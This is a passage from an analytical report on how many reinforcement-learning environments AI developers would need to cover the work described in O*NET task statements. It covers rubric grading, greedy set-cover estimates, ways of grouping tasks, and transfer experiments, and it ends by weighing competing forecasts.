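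The rubrics' contents probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Rubric writers can easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it could be wrong or long-winded. This comparison's percentages may not carry over to other settings, because the judges were models and larger trained models may behave differently. But an employer who has to read the agent's reports would care about the qualities that got worse.

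How well a model can apply a rubric also depends on the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations between models' and experts' scores ranging from 0.40 to 0.94. The lowest were mainly in open-ended counselling and complex clinical text. For financial reports, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) found that models agreed with human analysts slightly more often (85%) than the analysts agreed with each other (81%).

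But a training grader scores only answers that models wrote, and those may be harder to judge. In *BenGER*, a model judge passed a test of whether it could replace a human reviewer for solutions written by people, but failed it for solutions written by models when the reference was a single expert's marks. Developers also use weaker graders for efficiency. *Agent-R²* (2026), which trained an agent to produce office documents, used a simpler judge during training because a more thorough one that could inspect the work with tools was too inefficient.

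Rubrics therefore seem most useful where good work mainly means including the right things, as in a handover note or a standard compliance report. They are riskier for legal opinions or investment advice, where one confident mistake can outweigh ten correct points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research in which using programs to check questions with definite answers and rubrics to score open-ended ones worked better than either method alone. For a financial report, a program could recalculate the totals while a model scored the explanation.

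### Verifiability may affect speed more than possibility

Work without a good grader today may not stay that way. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which doing a task generates data that makes machines better at it:

machine productivity at a task = f × (effective data)^η

Here η is between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. The value of f varies by task, and Farboodi and colleagues suggest that it might be higher for tasks that are easier to verify, because those tasks yield useful data faster. If η were 0.5, a task whose f is a quarter of another's would need 16 times as much effective data to reach the same productivity.

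A task's effective data also includes data that spills over from related tasks. If chains of these spillovers connect all tasks, the model economy eventually becomes fully automated, though the share of tasks left to people can shrink very slowly. On these assumptions, being hard to verify only delays a task's automation.

Farboodi and colleagues offer verifiability as one of several possible interpretations of f in this model, and they don't test it. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink therefore overstate the model's support when they cite it as an argument that verifiability and frequent rewards are the main influences on how well tasks generate training data. The model is still a useful reminder that any limit on coverage should be stated with a date, because graders improve and training on work that is easy to grade may also help with work that isn't.

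### A ceiling with a doubtful band

An estimator can allow for this by giving coverage as a range. The low end includes only work that a program can check. The high end adds work that probably needs a rubric. Neither end includes work that depends on contested judgment or distant outcomes.

The verification scores roughly show how wide the range is. The cut-offs below are judgment calls, but they match the published quartiles.

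| Group | Verification score | Share of all task statements |
|---|---|---|
| Probably checkable | 7 to 10 | At least 14% |
| Doubtful | 4 to 6 | At most 28% |
| Probably no usable reward | 1 to 3 | At least 14% |
| Physical | Not scored | 44% |

By this measure, software environments could give direct training in 14% to 42% of the task statements. Even the low end may be optimistic, because it relies on the prompt's assumption that graders would improve. The bottom group probably overlaps heavily with the statements that are hard to simulate, so an estimator who has already removed those would double-count many statements by subtracting the whole group.

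To get coverage by wages, an estimator has to repeat the sorting using each statement's wage weight. The range could move in either direction, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no clear link between an occupation's index and its average salary after accounting for seniority.

The doubtful band is wide enough to justify some expense to narrow it. A developer could sample statements from it, train an agent on each with a rubric, and show experts work from before and after training without telling them which is which or what the rubric contained. If the experts prefer the later work, the statement belongs in the low end of the range. Otherwise it should stay in doubt, even if the agent's rubric scores have doubled.

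## Grouping tasks that share the same activities

The biggest uncertainty in the estimate is k, the number of task statements that one environment can stand for. An estimator can calculate k instead of guessing it by listing candidate environments, working out which statements each would cover, and looking for the fewest environments that together reach a chosen share of wages. Finding a short list is fairly easy, because a simple method always comes reasonably close to the shortest possible. Deciding which statements belong together is much harder, and published groupings of O\*NET's statements range from about 9 statements per group to about 700.

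### A covering problem

Each candidate environment covers a set of task statements, and the sets can overlap. The estimator wants the smallest list of environments that reaches a target for wage-weighted coverage, which in letters is

F(S) = Σ wₜcₜ(S) ÷ Σ wₜ

Here S is the set of chosen environments, wₜ is the wage weight of statement t, and cₜ(S) is 1 if any environment in S covers t and 0 otherwise. A statement counts only once, so another environment for the same work adds nothing.

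Suppose there are six task statements and four environments that a developer could build.

| Task statement (invented wages) | Wages | Accounts office | Front desk | Billing helpdesk | Document templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile bank records | $4 billion | ✓ | | | |
| Record payments | $1 billion | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Issue invoices | $5 billion | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Answer customers' questions | $5 billion | | ✓ | ✓ | |
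| Schedule appointments | $3 billion | | ✓ | | |
| Draft letters | $2 billion | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Total | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion | $7 billion |

The accounts office and the front desk together cover everything, so two environments are enough and k is 3. The billing helpdesk covers the most wages by itself, but it isn't in the best pair because most of its work overlaps with the other two.

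An estimator can check every combination of four candidates by hand, but the *Gym-Anything* catalogue has 1,400 categories of software. If each category is a candidate, there are more than 10^150 ways to choose 100 of them.

### The greedy method and its guarantee

A simpler approach, which computer scientists call the greedy method, is to keep adding whichever environment covers the most wages not yet covered. In the example, the estimator would start with the billing helpdesk, which covers $11 billion, and then add the front desk, which covers another $5 billion from scheduling and letters. These two cover $16 billion, or 80% of what the best pair covers. Adding the accounts office covers the rest of the list, so the greedy method needs three environments when two would be enough.

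Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, give the proof of a 1978 result that, for a fixed number of choices, the greedy method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. The result requires diminishing returns, meaning that an environment never adds more to a long list than it would have added to a shorter version of the same list. Coverage has diminishing returns because a longer list never leaves more work uncovered.

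Suppose the best list has m environments. Adding all of them to the greedy list would close any gap between the two lists' coverage, so at least one of them must close 1/m of the gap or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much as that one. Each step therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/m) of the gap, and after m steps

greedy coverage ≥ best coverage × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^m)

The multiplier is 75% when m is 2, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as m grows.

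The 63% is a share of what the best list would cover, not of the economy's wages. If the best 100 environments would cover 80% of wages, 100 greedy choices are guaranteed to cover only about 51%. By the same inequality, choosing twice as many environments guarantees 86% of the best list's coverage, and choosing three times as many guarantees 95%, so 300 greedy choices would cover at least 76% of wages. A greedy count can therefore be two or three times too high in the worst case, which is modest compared with the uncertainty about k.

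The guarantee improves when environments overlap less. If every environment would keep at least half its value after the developer had built all the others, Dutta and colleagues' formula raises the minimum from 63% to 79%. With no overlap, the greedy method finds the best list.

Differences in cost can cause more trouble. Suppose a developer has $10 million and chooses environments by the wages they cover per dollar of building cost. One environment costs $1 million and covers $2 billion of wages, while another costs $10 million and covers $10 billion. The developer builds the first because it has the better ratio, then can't afford the second, and ends up with $2 billion of coverage instead of $10 billion. To guard against this, the developer can compare the finished list with the best single environment the budget would allow.

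### Deciding what belongs together

These calculations take the ticks in the table as given. Filling in the table for 10,600 non-physical task statements and 1,400 categories of software would require nearly 15 million decisions about whether to tick a cell. It's more practical to sort the statements into groups first and treat each group as a candidate environment. There are several ways to do this, and each can put tasks that need different environments in the same group or separate tasks that could share one.

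| Group by | Can wrongly join | Can wrongly separate |
|---|---|---|
| Work activity | Matching a café's till receipts and auditing a bank | Reconciling an account and then correcting the errors |
| Similar wording | Closing a customer's bank account and closing a firm's accounts for the year | "Post entries to the ledger" and "record transactions" |
| Tools | A baker's recipe and a brewer's alcohol calculation | The same payroll in two rival programs |
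| Capabilities | Any two jobs that require reading, arithmetic and writing | One job that two people break down differently |

Wrongly joining statements makes the number of environments too low, and wrongly separating them makes it too high.

The crudest way to group tasks by their wording is to match identical text. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026), a paper on how occupations' tasks change over time, removed punctuation, common words and word endings from a large collection of task statements. This reduced the number of distinct statements by 27%, from 134,897 to 98,937. The collection spans many releases of the data, so the figure doesn't show how much repetition there is within a single release. Matching text also can't detect when two statements describe the same activity in different words.

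Researchers therefore use embeddings, in which a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, often more than a thousand. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and software can measure how close any two are. But two statements that match closely can still differ greatly in how much work they cover. In *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, an old statement about installing custom equipment to change a car's appearance matched two O\*NET statements. One is about reading specifications or asking customers what modifications they want. The other is about assembling and installing equipment with hand and power tools, and doesn't mention cars. An environment for customising cars would cover only a small part of the work that this broader statement describes.

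The text being embedded matters as much as the method. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) added the occupation's title to each of 18,796 task statements and sorted them into 400 clusters of 12 to 142 statements each. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), by contrast, had a language model rewrite the statements without field-specific vocabulary, and used only occupations that require at least moderate preparation. The researchers then examined 108 clusters by hand and reduced them to 18 work activities.

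Adding the title tends to keep a bookkeeper's statements together, which suits a developer who wants to build one accounts office. Removing the vocabulary brings together work with similar steps in different fields, such as comparing two sets of records in a bank and in a warehouse, but it can also make the groups too broad. One of the 108 clusters, with 93 statements about clinical, surgical and nursing support, ended up in a general category for carrying out procedures. That may be reasonable for a benchmark, but a hospital ward and a factory's inspection routine wouldn't share an environment.

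If each group needed exactly one environment, the published groupings would give very different totals for the 10,600 non-physical statements.

| Grouping | Groups | Statements per group | Environments for 10,600 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* | 18 | 692 | 15 |
| Clusters in *How are AI agents used?* | 400 | 47 | 230 |
| O\*NET's detailed work activities | 2,087 | 9 | 1,200 |

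None of these groupings was meant to count environments. For instance, the researchers chose the number 400 in advance. They wanted to match software tools for AI agents to task statements, and they grouped the statements because the full list was too long for their language model to read at once. Choosing 800 groups instead would have halved the average number of statements per group but shown nothing new about work.

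The choice of method also affects the results. Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) matched conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET statements in two ways, directly and through clusters. The two sets of results were only weakly correlated for individual statements, though they agreed better about broad occupational patterns. Part of the problem, according to the paper, is that many O\*NET statements are very similar or overlap.

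An estimator can correct a grouping by checking a sample of the groups. People who do the work would read all the statements in a few dozen groups and say how many environments each group needs. If a typical group of 47 statements needs four, k is about 12 instead of 47. This check finds only the statements that the software wrongly grouped together. To find those it wrongly separated, the reviewers also have to compare statements with their closest matches in other groups.

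### The same examples can look narrow or broad

The choice of groups also explains why the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied cover only 56.5% of the major occupational groups (domains) but 85.4% of the general work activities (skills). Wang and colleagues sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 examples, adding a few at a time from each large benchmark until new ones contributed little coverage. GPT-5 labeled each sampled example with every O\*NET category that applied, and its labels agreed with those of two human annotators about 90% of the time.

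Different occupations share activities, so one example can count towards several activities within a single field. Fixing a program, for instance, might involve getting information, analysing data and working with computers. About a third of the examples (32.6%) involved four or more skills, but only 8.5% belonged to four or more domains.

Many activities also apply equally to digital and physical work. An agent that checks a server for faults might get credit for inspecting equipment, even though most people who inspect equipment do it in person. The 85.4% is therefore weak evidence of how much of each activity the benchmarks represent.

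Individual benchmarks don't all look broader when measured by skill.

| Benchmark | Examples | Domains covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 1,000 | 8.7% | 44.4% |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 466 | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| GDPval (professional work) | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |

Planning a trip involves many activities within one line of business. GAIA's questions range over many subjects, but answering them mostly involves the same few activities. To report a high percentage, a developer could choose whichever taxonomy suited the collection.

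The bigger problem is that one matching example is enough to count as coverage. Legal work accounts for 0.3% of the examples and management for 1.4%, but both count as covered just as fully as computing does. If each of GDPval's 220 examples represented a different O\*NET task statement, they would cover 1.2% of the 18,838 statements, compared with 47.8% of the domains.

Partial credit would make such figures more informative. An estimator might decide that a task statement needs 50 training tasks and set cₜ to the number available divided by 50, capped at 1. A statement with five training tasks would then count as 10% covered. Returns still diminish under this rule, so the greedy guarantee still applies.

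The same is true of probabilistic coverage, which *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that one environment covers a statement and a 50% chance that another does. If the two chances are independent, the statement counts as 80% covered (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) when both environments are on the list. This is a convenient way to handle doubtful groupings, but the chances may not be independent, since a reviewer who misunderstands the statement would probably be wrong about both environments.

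### From task statements to physical simulations

The nearest published answer to the question of how many environments to build is for physical work. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, from October 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck selected 120 simulations for training robots and built 25 of them. They began with the wage weight of each O\*NET task statement. A language model estimated how much of the work was physical and split that part into small actions, such as threading a bolt or pouring a liquid. The value of an action is

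value of an action = sum over statements of (statement's value × physical share × action's share of the physical work)

If a statement is worth $1 billion, 60% of the work is physical, and tightening makes up a quarter of the physical part, the statement contributes $150 million to tightening. The actions' shares add up to one within each statement, so splitting a job into more actions doesn't make it more valuable.

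Aggarwal and Welleck then grouped actions that a single adjustable simulation could reproduce. Two actions belong together only if they differ in nothing but objects and scale. Everything else must match, including the order of contacts, the part of the robot that does the work, the type of material and the test for completion. They warn that "sharing wording or purpose is not enough". One group, "tighten", contains 529 actions from different tasks, including driving screws, threading spark plugs and tensioning straps.

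A similar rule would work for office work. Two statements could share an environment if the agent needs the same kinds of files and tools, produces the same kind of result and is scored by the same grader, with only the data changing. Reconciling a bakery's bank account and a law firm's would pass this test, but reconciling an account and forecasting sales would not, even if both use a spreadsheet.

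Even a strict grouping rule leaves some doubt about how many actions a simulation covers. In the simulation that Aggarwal and Welleck built for tightening screws, a robot attaches a sensor to an aluminium frame with four small screws. The simulation's listed objects don't include spark plugs or straps. It might represent all 529 actions in the group, but a robot can't practise all of them there unless someone adds the missing objects.

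The 120 simulations came from a series of selections, each adding to the ones before:

- 20 for the most economic value
- 20 for healthcare, education, protective services and transportation
- 20 for engineering, computing and science
- 23 spread across the 22 civilian major groups
- 9 for niche occupations
- 8 for neglected capabilities, such as handling fluids and cloth
- 20 for everyday activities such as cooking and cleaning

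Only the first 20 came from a search purely for economic value. The everyday activities come from a survey of how Americans spend their time, and Aggarwal and Welleck kept them separate because there is no natural way to convert between hours and dollars.

Aggarwal and Welleck define coverage as a share of economic value, but in describing the selection they don't report the share that the 120 simulations reach, or the share for the 25 they built, so we can't conclude that 120 environments cover most physical work. They repeated the selection using only the physics a simulation needs, and again using only the abilities a robot needs. Each run selected exactly 120 groups, which suggests that 120 was a limit set in advance. The three lists contained 195 different groups in total, so which simulations seemed worth building depended heavily on how they defined a capability.

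An action counts as covered if agents can practise it, whether or not they can already do it. The 25 finished simulations contain 200 training and test tasks, eight per simulation. Three frontier models attempted 25 test tasks and completed none. On 25 easier tasks, the best of the three, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded 32% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the practice is useful. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that could perform two tasks with a gift box, and Aggarwal and Welleck trained a small robot-control model on the programs' successful runs. The model's success rate on those tasks rose from 0% to 53%. But the training and the test both used the gift box, so the result doesn't show that practising one action in a group helps with the others.

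### When environments are only useful together

The greedy guarantee doesn't apply to Aggarwal and Welleck's selection because they count an action as covered only when the chosen simulations together supply every capability it requires. They identified 1,031 required capabilities for robots and 1,092 for physics.

For example, suppose a simulation of pouring and a simulation of tightening each cover $1 billion of work on their own. Together they cover another $8 billion of work that requires both capabilities, such as changing a car's oil. Simulations of folding cloth and writing on a whiteboard cover $2 billion each and no additional work together. A developer who can build only two simulations and uses the greedy method will choose folding and writing, which cover $4 billion. Pouring and tightening would have covered $10 billion, so the greedy choice achieves 40% of the best possible value.

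Dutta and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for such cases, 1 − e^(−γ), where γ is the lowest ratio of the value environments add separately to the value they add together. Environments for pouring and tightening add $2 billion separately and $10 billion together, so γ is 0.2 and the guarantee falls to 18%. If they added nothing separately, γ would be 0 and there would be no guarantee.

Aggarwal and Welleck avoided most of this problem by using an exact method within each batch. But they chose the batches one after another, so they could have missed a valuable combination whose parts fell into different batches.

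Their definition also counts work that no simulation contains. An oil change could count as covered if a robot had practised pouring in one simulation and tightening in another, even if it had never attempted an oil change. Similarly, bank reconciliation would count as covered once an office agent had separate environments for the accounting program, the bank's website and email. The agent may not be able to combine what it learns in each, so an estimator shouldn't assume this transfer when counting.

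A more cautious approach treats each combination of applications as its own candidate environment. Each candidate then covers complete task statements by itself, so the 63% guarantee applies again. The 1,400 categories of software could form about 980,000 pairs and 456 million groups of three, but most of these would be useless. The estimate only has to include the combinations that appear when people list the software required for a sample of real task statements.

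## Testing whether training in some environments carries over to others

A group of 47 task statements justifies a sharing factor of 47 only if an agent that trains on some of them also improves at the rest. Reviewers can judge whether the statements need the same files, tools and grader, but only an experiment can show whether practice carries over. Practice has carried over in most experiments so far, though agents usually gain far less on unfamiliar software than they would from practising on it directly.

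### What a fair test needs

*Near transfer* is improvement on new work with familiar tools, such as reconciling a law firm's bank account after practising on a bakery's. *Far transfer* is improvement on work with unfamiliar tools, files or graders, such as scheduling freight after practising only on bank accounts. No sharp line separates the two, and moving to a rival accounting program, for example, falls in between.

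A simple way to measure either is the ratio

r = gain on work the agent didn't train on ÷ gain from training on that work directly

Suppose an agent issues 20% of invoices correctly. Training it on invoices raises this to 60%, while training it on bank reconciliation instead raises it to 30%. The gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so r is 10/40, or 0.25.

The ratio leads to an estimate of k. If a group has n statements, a developer builds an environment for just one of them, and partial improvement counts in proportion, then

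k = 1 + (n − 1) × r

With n = 47 and r = 0.25, k is 12.5. But an employer may have no use for an agent that is only a quarter of the way to competence. If a statement counts as covered only when the agent reaches 80% of the gain from direct training, the same result gives k = 1. Whoever makes the estimate has to choose this threshold before looking at the results, because it can affect k more than the experiment's result does.

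To measure far transfer, researchers have to keep whole applications or whole occupations out of training. Holding out individual tasks isn't enough, because the agent would still learn where the menus are from the other tasks in the same application. Researchers also have to exclude anything very similar to what they hold out, since an agent that has practised in LibreOffice Calc has practised much of what it needs for Excel.

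Researchers also have to hold the total amount of training constant when they compare different numbers of environments. Going from 10 environments to 80 with 300 attempts in each produces eight times as much data, so a better score could come from variety or from more practice. The cleanest design has four runs, combining a small or large number of environments with a small or large amount of data. Researchers need to repeat each run with different randomly chosen environments, because some environments are more useful for training than others.

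### More applications or more practice

In *CUA-GYM*, Wang and colleagues completed three of those four runs. They used distillation because reinforcement learning would have been too expensive for this comparison. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted the training tasks, and a smaller model learned to imitate the successful attempts. They drew the environments from their mock websites and tested the smaller model on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications.

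| | 10 environments | 80 environments |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 attempts in total | 300 each | 38 each |
| 6,000 attempts in total | Not run | 75 each |

With 3,000 attempts, increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 improved the score modestly. Keeping the 80 environments and doubling the attempts improved it by substantially more.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the wider pool brought gains "that trajectory volume alone cannot recover" (a trajectory is the record of one attempt). The missing run, with 10 environments and 600 attempts in each, would test this. If it had matched the score of the run with 80 environments and 75 attempts in each, variety would have added nothing at that volume. The claim may well be true, but the experiment shows only that variety helped somewhat at the lower volume.

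In the main experiment, reinforcement learning on 10,858 tasks from more than 80 environments raised the smaller of two models from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. These gains are partly near transfer, because the training pool, like the benchmark, included desktop programs such as LibreOffice Calc.

WebArena is a harder test of transfer because its copies of websites don't overlap with the mocks. The smaller model gained 3.7 points on it, and the larger model gained 2.0. This difference may mean little, since the larger model started from a higher score and Wang and colleagues did their largest runs only once. But the results don't support the idea that bigger models transfer more.

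### Applications the agent has never used

Aggarwal and colleagues came close to measuring r directly by holding out whole applications. They trained a small, 2-billion-parameter model on successful attempts from 25% or 50% of their 200 *Gym-Anything* applications, then compared it with a model trained on all 200.

Training on 25% of the applications raised the average score from 16.7 to 24.2 out of 100 on software in the training set, and from 12.3 to 14.1 on other software. Across both subset sizes, partial training achieved 65% to 87% of the full gain on software in the training set and 22% to 27% on other software, which puts r at about a quarter.

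Even on familiar software, the model achieved less than the full gain, so adding other applications must have improved its performance there, either through transfer or because it trained on more data overall. If every application had about the same amount to gain, training on a quarter of them produced 33% to 42% of the total gain across all 200. (The low end is 0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 22%.) Training on each application therefore produced 1.3 to 1.7 times its proportional share of the gain, which is useful but far less than a factor of ten.

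The same study found that doubling the data raised the overall score by roughly 3.5 points, whether the extra data came from more applications or from more tasks across all 200. On that trend, 100 applications with all their tasks would score about the same as 200 with half their tasks. This fits the modest effect of variety in *CUA-GYM*. However, Aggarwal and colleagues note that larger models may generalise better. Their model fully completed only 4.4% of test tasks after training on all the data.

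Two other results are more encouraging, although neither gives a value for r. *SoftwareGym* (2026) reports training an agent in synthesised applications, without using any of OSWorld's own. The share of OSWorld tasks the agent completed at least once in three attempts rose from 41.4% to 57.0%. The synthesised applications may include some much like OSWorld's, so part of the gain could be near transfer.

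*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026), from Surge AI, describes training a model in one detailed environment, a simulated customer-support organisation with 23 tools. The model's pass rate on new tasks in that environment rose by 11.4 points, and its scores on three outside benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. The largest outside gain was in retail customer service, which is similar to the work it trained on. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that one good environment can produce broad gains, but the result suggests that breadth may not always require many environments.

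### More settings for the same budget

Adding training tasks in one setting makes an agent better in that setting, but *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adapting to new settings is a different objective. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful experiment on this difference in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish "worlds", such as separate software repositories, apps or websites, from structural variants of one world, such as the same repository with a different testing tool. An environment, as this report counts them, is closer to a world than to a variant.

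For each kind of data, they fitted the curve

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

L is a measure of failure (the negative logarithm of the success rate), D is the amount of data, and L∞ is the failure that no amount of that data removes. A larger α means that each doubling of D removes a larger share of the failure above L∞.

| What the developer doubles | α | Removable failure eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
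| Structural variants | 0.28 | 18% |
| Training tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| Repeated attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |

In one comparison, He et al. kept the computing budget and the number of environment instances (64) fixed. Training on eight variants of each of eight software repositories, instead of 64 variants of one, raised success on unseen repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%. They also found that adding training tasks had almost no effect when there were very few environments.

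This seems to contradict *CUA-GYM*, where extra data helped more than extra environments. But the extra attempts in *CUA-GYM* probably included many new training tasks, which help more than repeats, and 38 examples per application may have been too few to learn from by imitation. He and colleagues also tested transfer only within one kind of work at a time. They found that training an agent to repair some software projects helps it repair others, which justifies grouping software projects together but isn't evidence for or against grouping bookkeeping with law.

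Cost can reverse the ranking. He and colleagues calculate that a new world is the best purchase if it costs less than about $40, roughly 220 times the $0.18 they paid for a synthetic training task. If the same ratio held at the commercial prices Barber and Denain report, a $20,000 website replica would be worth buying, because it costs as much as 10 to 100 training tasks. A $300,000 replica of a product like Slack costs as much as 150 to 1,500 tasks, so writing more tasks for existing software would often be better value.

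Several other experiments with a fixed budget also favour variety:

- *RLVE* compares training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and testing on 50 others. All four models did better with more environments, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems. These are reasoning puzzles, so the result may not carry over to office work.
- *POSEIDON* (2026) reports that drawing the same number of attempts from more scientific code repositories consistently improved training, with difficulty and the mix of task types also held fixed.
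- *Terminal-Universe* (2026) starts with 17,558 command-line environments and one request in each. Doubling the environments raised the score from 53.2 to 56.0, while doubling the requests or the solutions left it at about 54. The margins printed beside the first two scores are 4.1 and 3.3, however, so the gain could be noise.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) adds weaker evidence. Training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments led to better results in mathematics than training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. But the two sets differ in source as well as variety.

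*Agent-World* (2026) tests the largest range, from no environments to 1,978. The average score in four areas, including web search and airline customer service, rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains were steep up to 500 environments and smaller after that. This is weak evidence that 500 environments are nearly enough, because scores in four areas show little about what models learned from the other 1,478. For example, a hospital billing environment might be essential for learning that work but add nothing to an airline score.

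*EnvFactory* (2026) also infers diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so one would expect a smaller gain from the second even if every environment were equally useful.

### When other training does harm

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much lower values of r. They trained models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were online shopping, question answering with a search engine, household chores described in text, a crafting game and a grid world. Training in the tested environment itself raised scores by an average of 51 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 41 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training in a different environment raised them by just over 3 points, so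 r was 0.07 to 0.08.

The results vary widely between pairs of environments, which the averages don't show. Training the larger model on search questions raised its shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, about a third of the gain from training on shopping itself. Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. In the other direction, training on shopping raised the search score by only 2 points, a seventh of the gain from training on search itself. So even when two kinds of work belong together, the number of statements an environment can stand for depends on which kind the developer builds it for.

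Training in the grid world cut the same model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the model came to rely on the list. An office environment that gives too many hints could cause the same problem.

One model can still learn many kinds of work despite these failures. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on shopping and then on the crafting game, it scored as well on the game as a model trained only on the game, and its shopping score barely fell. The results suggest that an agent can keep many skills but may need direct practice to learn each one.

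Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that training on more environments can lower average performance. They collected 200 environments that present information as images and trained on different numbers of them with the same computing budget. Performance went up and down as the number of environments increased.

They then selected 30 environments using a version of the greedy method. Each choice had to add new abilities, differ from the environments already chosen, and avoid conflicts, where two environments push the model's weights in opposite directions. Training on the selected 30 raised scores by an average of 96% over the original models, across two model sizes and both familiar and held-out environments. Training on all 200 raised scores by 43%, and training on 30 sampled evenly across human-made categories raised them by 45%.

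When Zhu and colleagues ignored conflict during selection, the smaller model's relative gain on held-out environments fell from 40% to 3%. This casts doubt on the covering calculation's assumption that adding an environment never reduces coverage. If it can, the greedy method's 63% guarantee no longer holds, and a longer list of environments isn't necessarily better.

The problem may be less severe for many office agents. When Zhu and colleagues presented the same environments as text, one model trained on the whole mixture performed only 1.3% worse than separately trained models, compared with 10.7% worse with images. Because the training budget was fixed, the model also practiced less in each environment when there were 200 than when there were 30, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have practiced enough in some of them.

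Transfer also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* describes strong transfer from mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, and little from abstract logic, which is rarer. A value of r measured on programming could therefore be too high for an occupation whose methods people seldom write about.

Better training methods can raise r without more environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that adding small amounts of irrelevant information to what an agent sees made it more robust in other domains. In a bookkeeping environment, this might mean adding a few messages unrelated to the accounts to the inbox. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning improved scores in unfamiliar tool domains by about one point, while a method that changes the environments as the agent improves gained 2.2 to 4.3 times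 as much. An estimate of k should therefore state its date and the training method it assumes.

### What the competing forecasts imply for k

The most optimistic forecast comes from Mechanize, a company that sells training environments. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, concede that narrow reinforcement learning generalises poorly. They expect this to change once developers train across thousands of diverse environments. Like Amodei, they reason from the history of pretraining, but they use GPT-3 as their example where he uses GPT-2.

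They also expect the training to require on the order of 10,000 years of practice at human speed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, trained on problems that would take a person about six years. To supply that much practice, they propose having agents rebuild existing programs from detailed specifications and grading the results against the originals.

If "thousands" means 3,000, dividing the 10,600 non-physical task statements by it gives a k of only 3.5. This understates the forecast, because Mechanize sees N as a threshold past which a trained agent could quickly adapt to work that isn't on any list. The same 3,000 environments would cover 10,600 statements or 100,000, so k would start small and then grow even if nobody built more environments.

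*Agent-World* provides some evidence against a sudden jump, since its gains shrank between 500 and 2,000 environments. But those environments all involve using software tools, and the experiment probably had far less than 10,000 years of practice. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that rebuilding software would lead to full automation, because a brilliant programmer isn't necessarily a competent manager.

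Mercor, which sells the labour of human experts to AI developers, expects people to keep teaching models. Foody (2025) argues in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* that people will teach a model each kind of work, such as filing taxes, once instead of doing it millions of times. As long as people can do some tasks that agents can't, developers will need people to create tests and training for those tasks.

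Foody's evidence is a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes made by an agent. At first everyone could find them, but six months later only 20 people could. When Mercor added more tools, along with tasks that would take a person over ten hours, all 100 could find mistakes again.

On this view, k could be high for the work agents do today, but the list of work to cover keeps getting longer and harder, so N never reaches a fixed value. The anecdote supports the claim that harder tasks are easy to find, but it doesn't show that each one needs its own environment. The agent may have failed mainly because it couldn't work for a long time, a skill it could perhaps learn in any environment. 80 of the 100 people ran out of mistakes to find within six months, which suggests rapid progress on any fixed set of work.

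A third view is that training carries over between common kinds of work, but rare work needs its own training. Patel's example of a biologist identifying cells on one laboratory's slides is an extreme case of rare work. Aggarwal and colleagues' results lead them to the milder conclusion that training has to be both diverse and specific to the software. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes adding specialised scientific and engineering programs to an agent's training, but this evidence is as ambiguous as the purchases Patel cites.

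This view makes a single average for k misleading. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,600 statements describe common work with a k of 50, and the other 2,600 describe rare work with a k of 1. The common work needs 160 environments and the rare work needs 2,600, so the average k is only 3.8, even though most statements can share an environment with many others. A developer could skip much of the rare work if it aimed to cover half of all wages, but not if it aimed for 95%.

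But rare work can resemble common work. A geographer and a market analyst may both clean a table of data and draw a map from it, and if agents already train on the analyst's version, the geographer's might not need its own environment. An estimator should therefore sort statements by how closely the work they describe resembles work that agents already practise, as well as by how few people do it.

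| Forecast | What happens to k | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of environments produce general ability | It rises sharply past a threshold | r stays near 0.25 as environments go from hundreds to thousands |
| People keep teaching what agents can't do | It may be high, but the list of work keeps growing | Agents trained on short tasks handle new, much longer ones |
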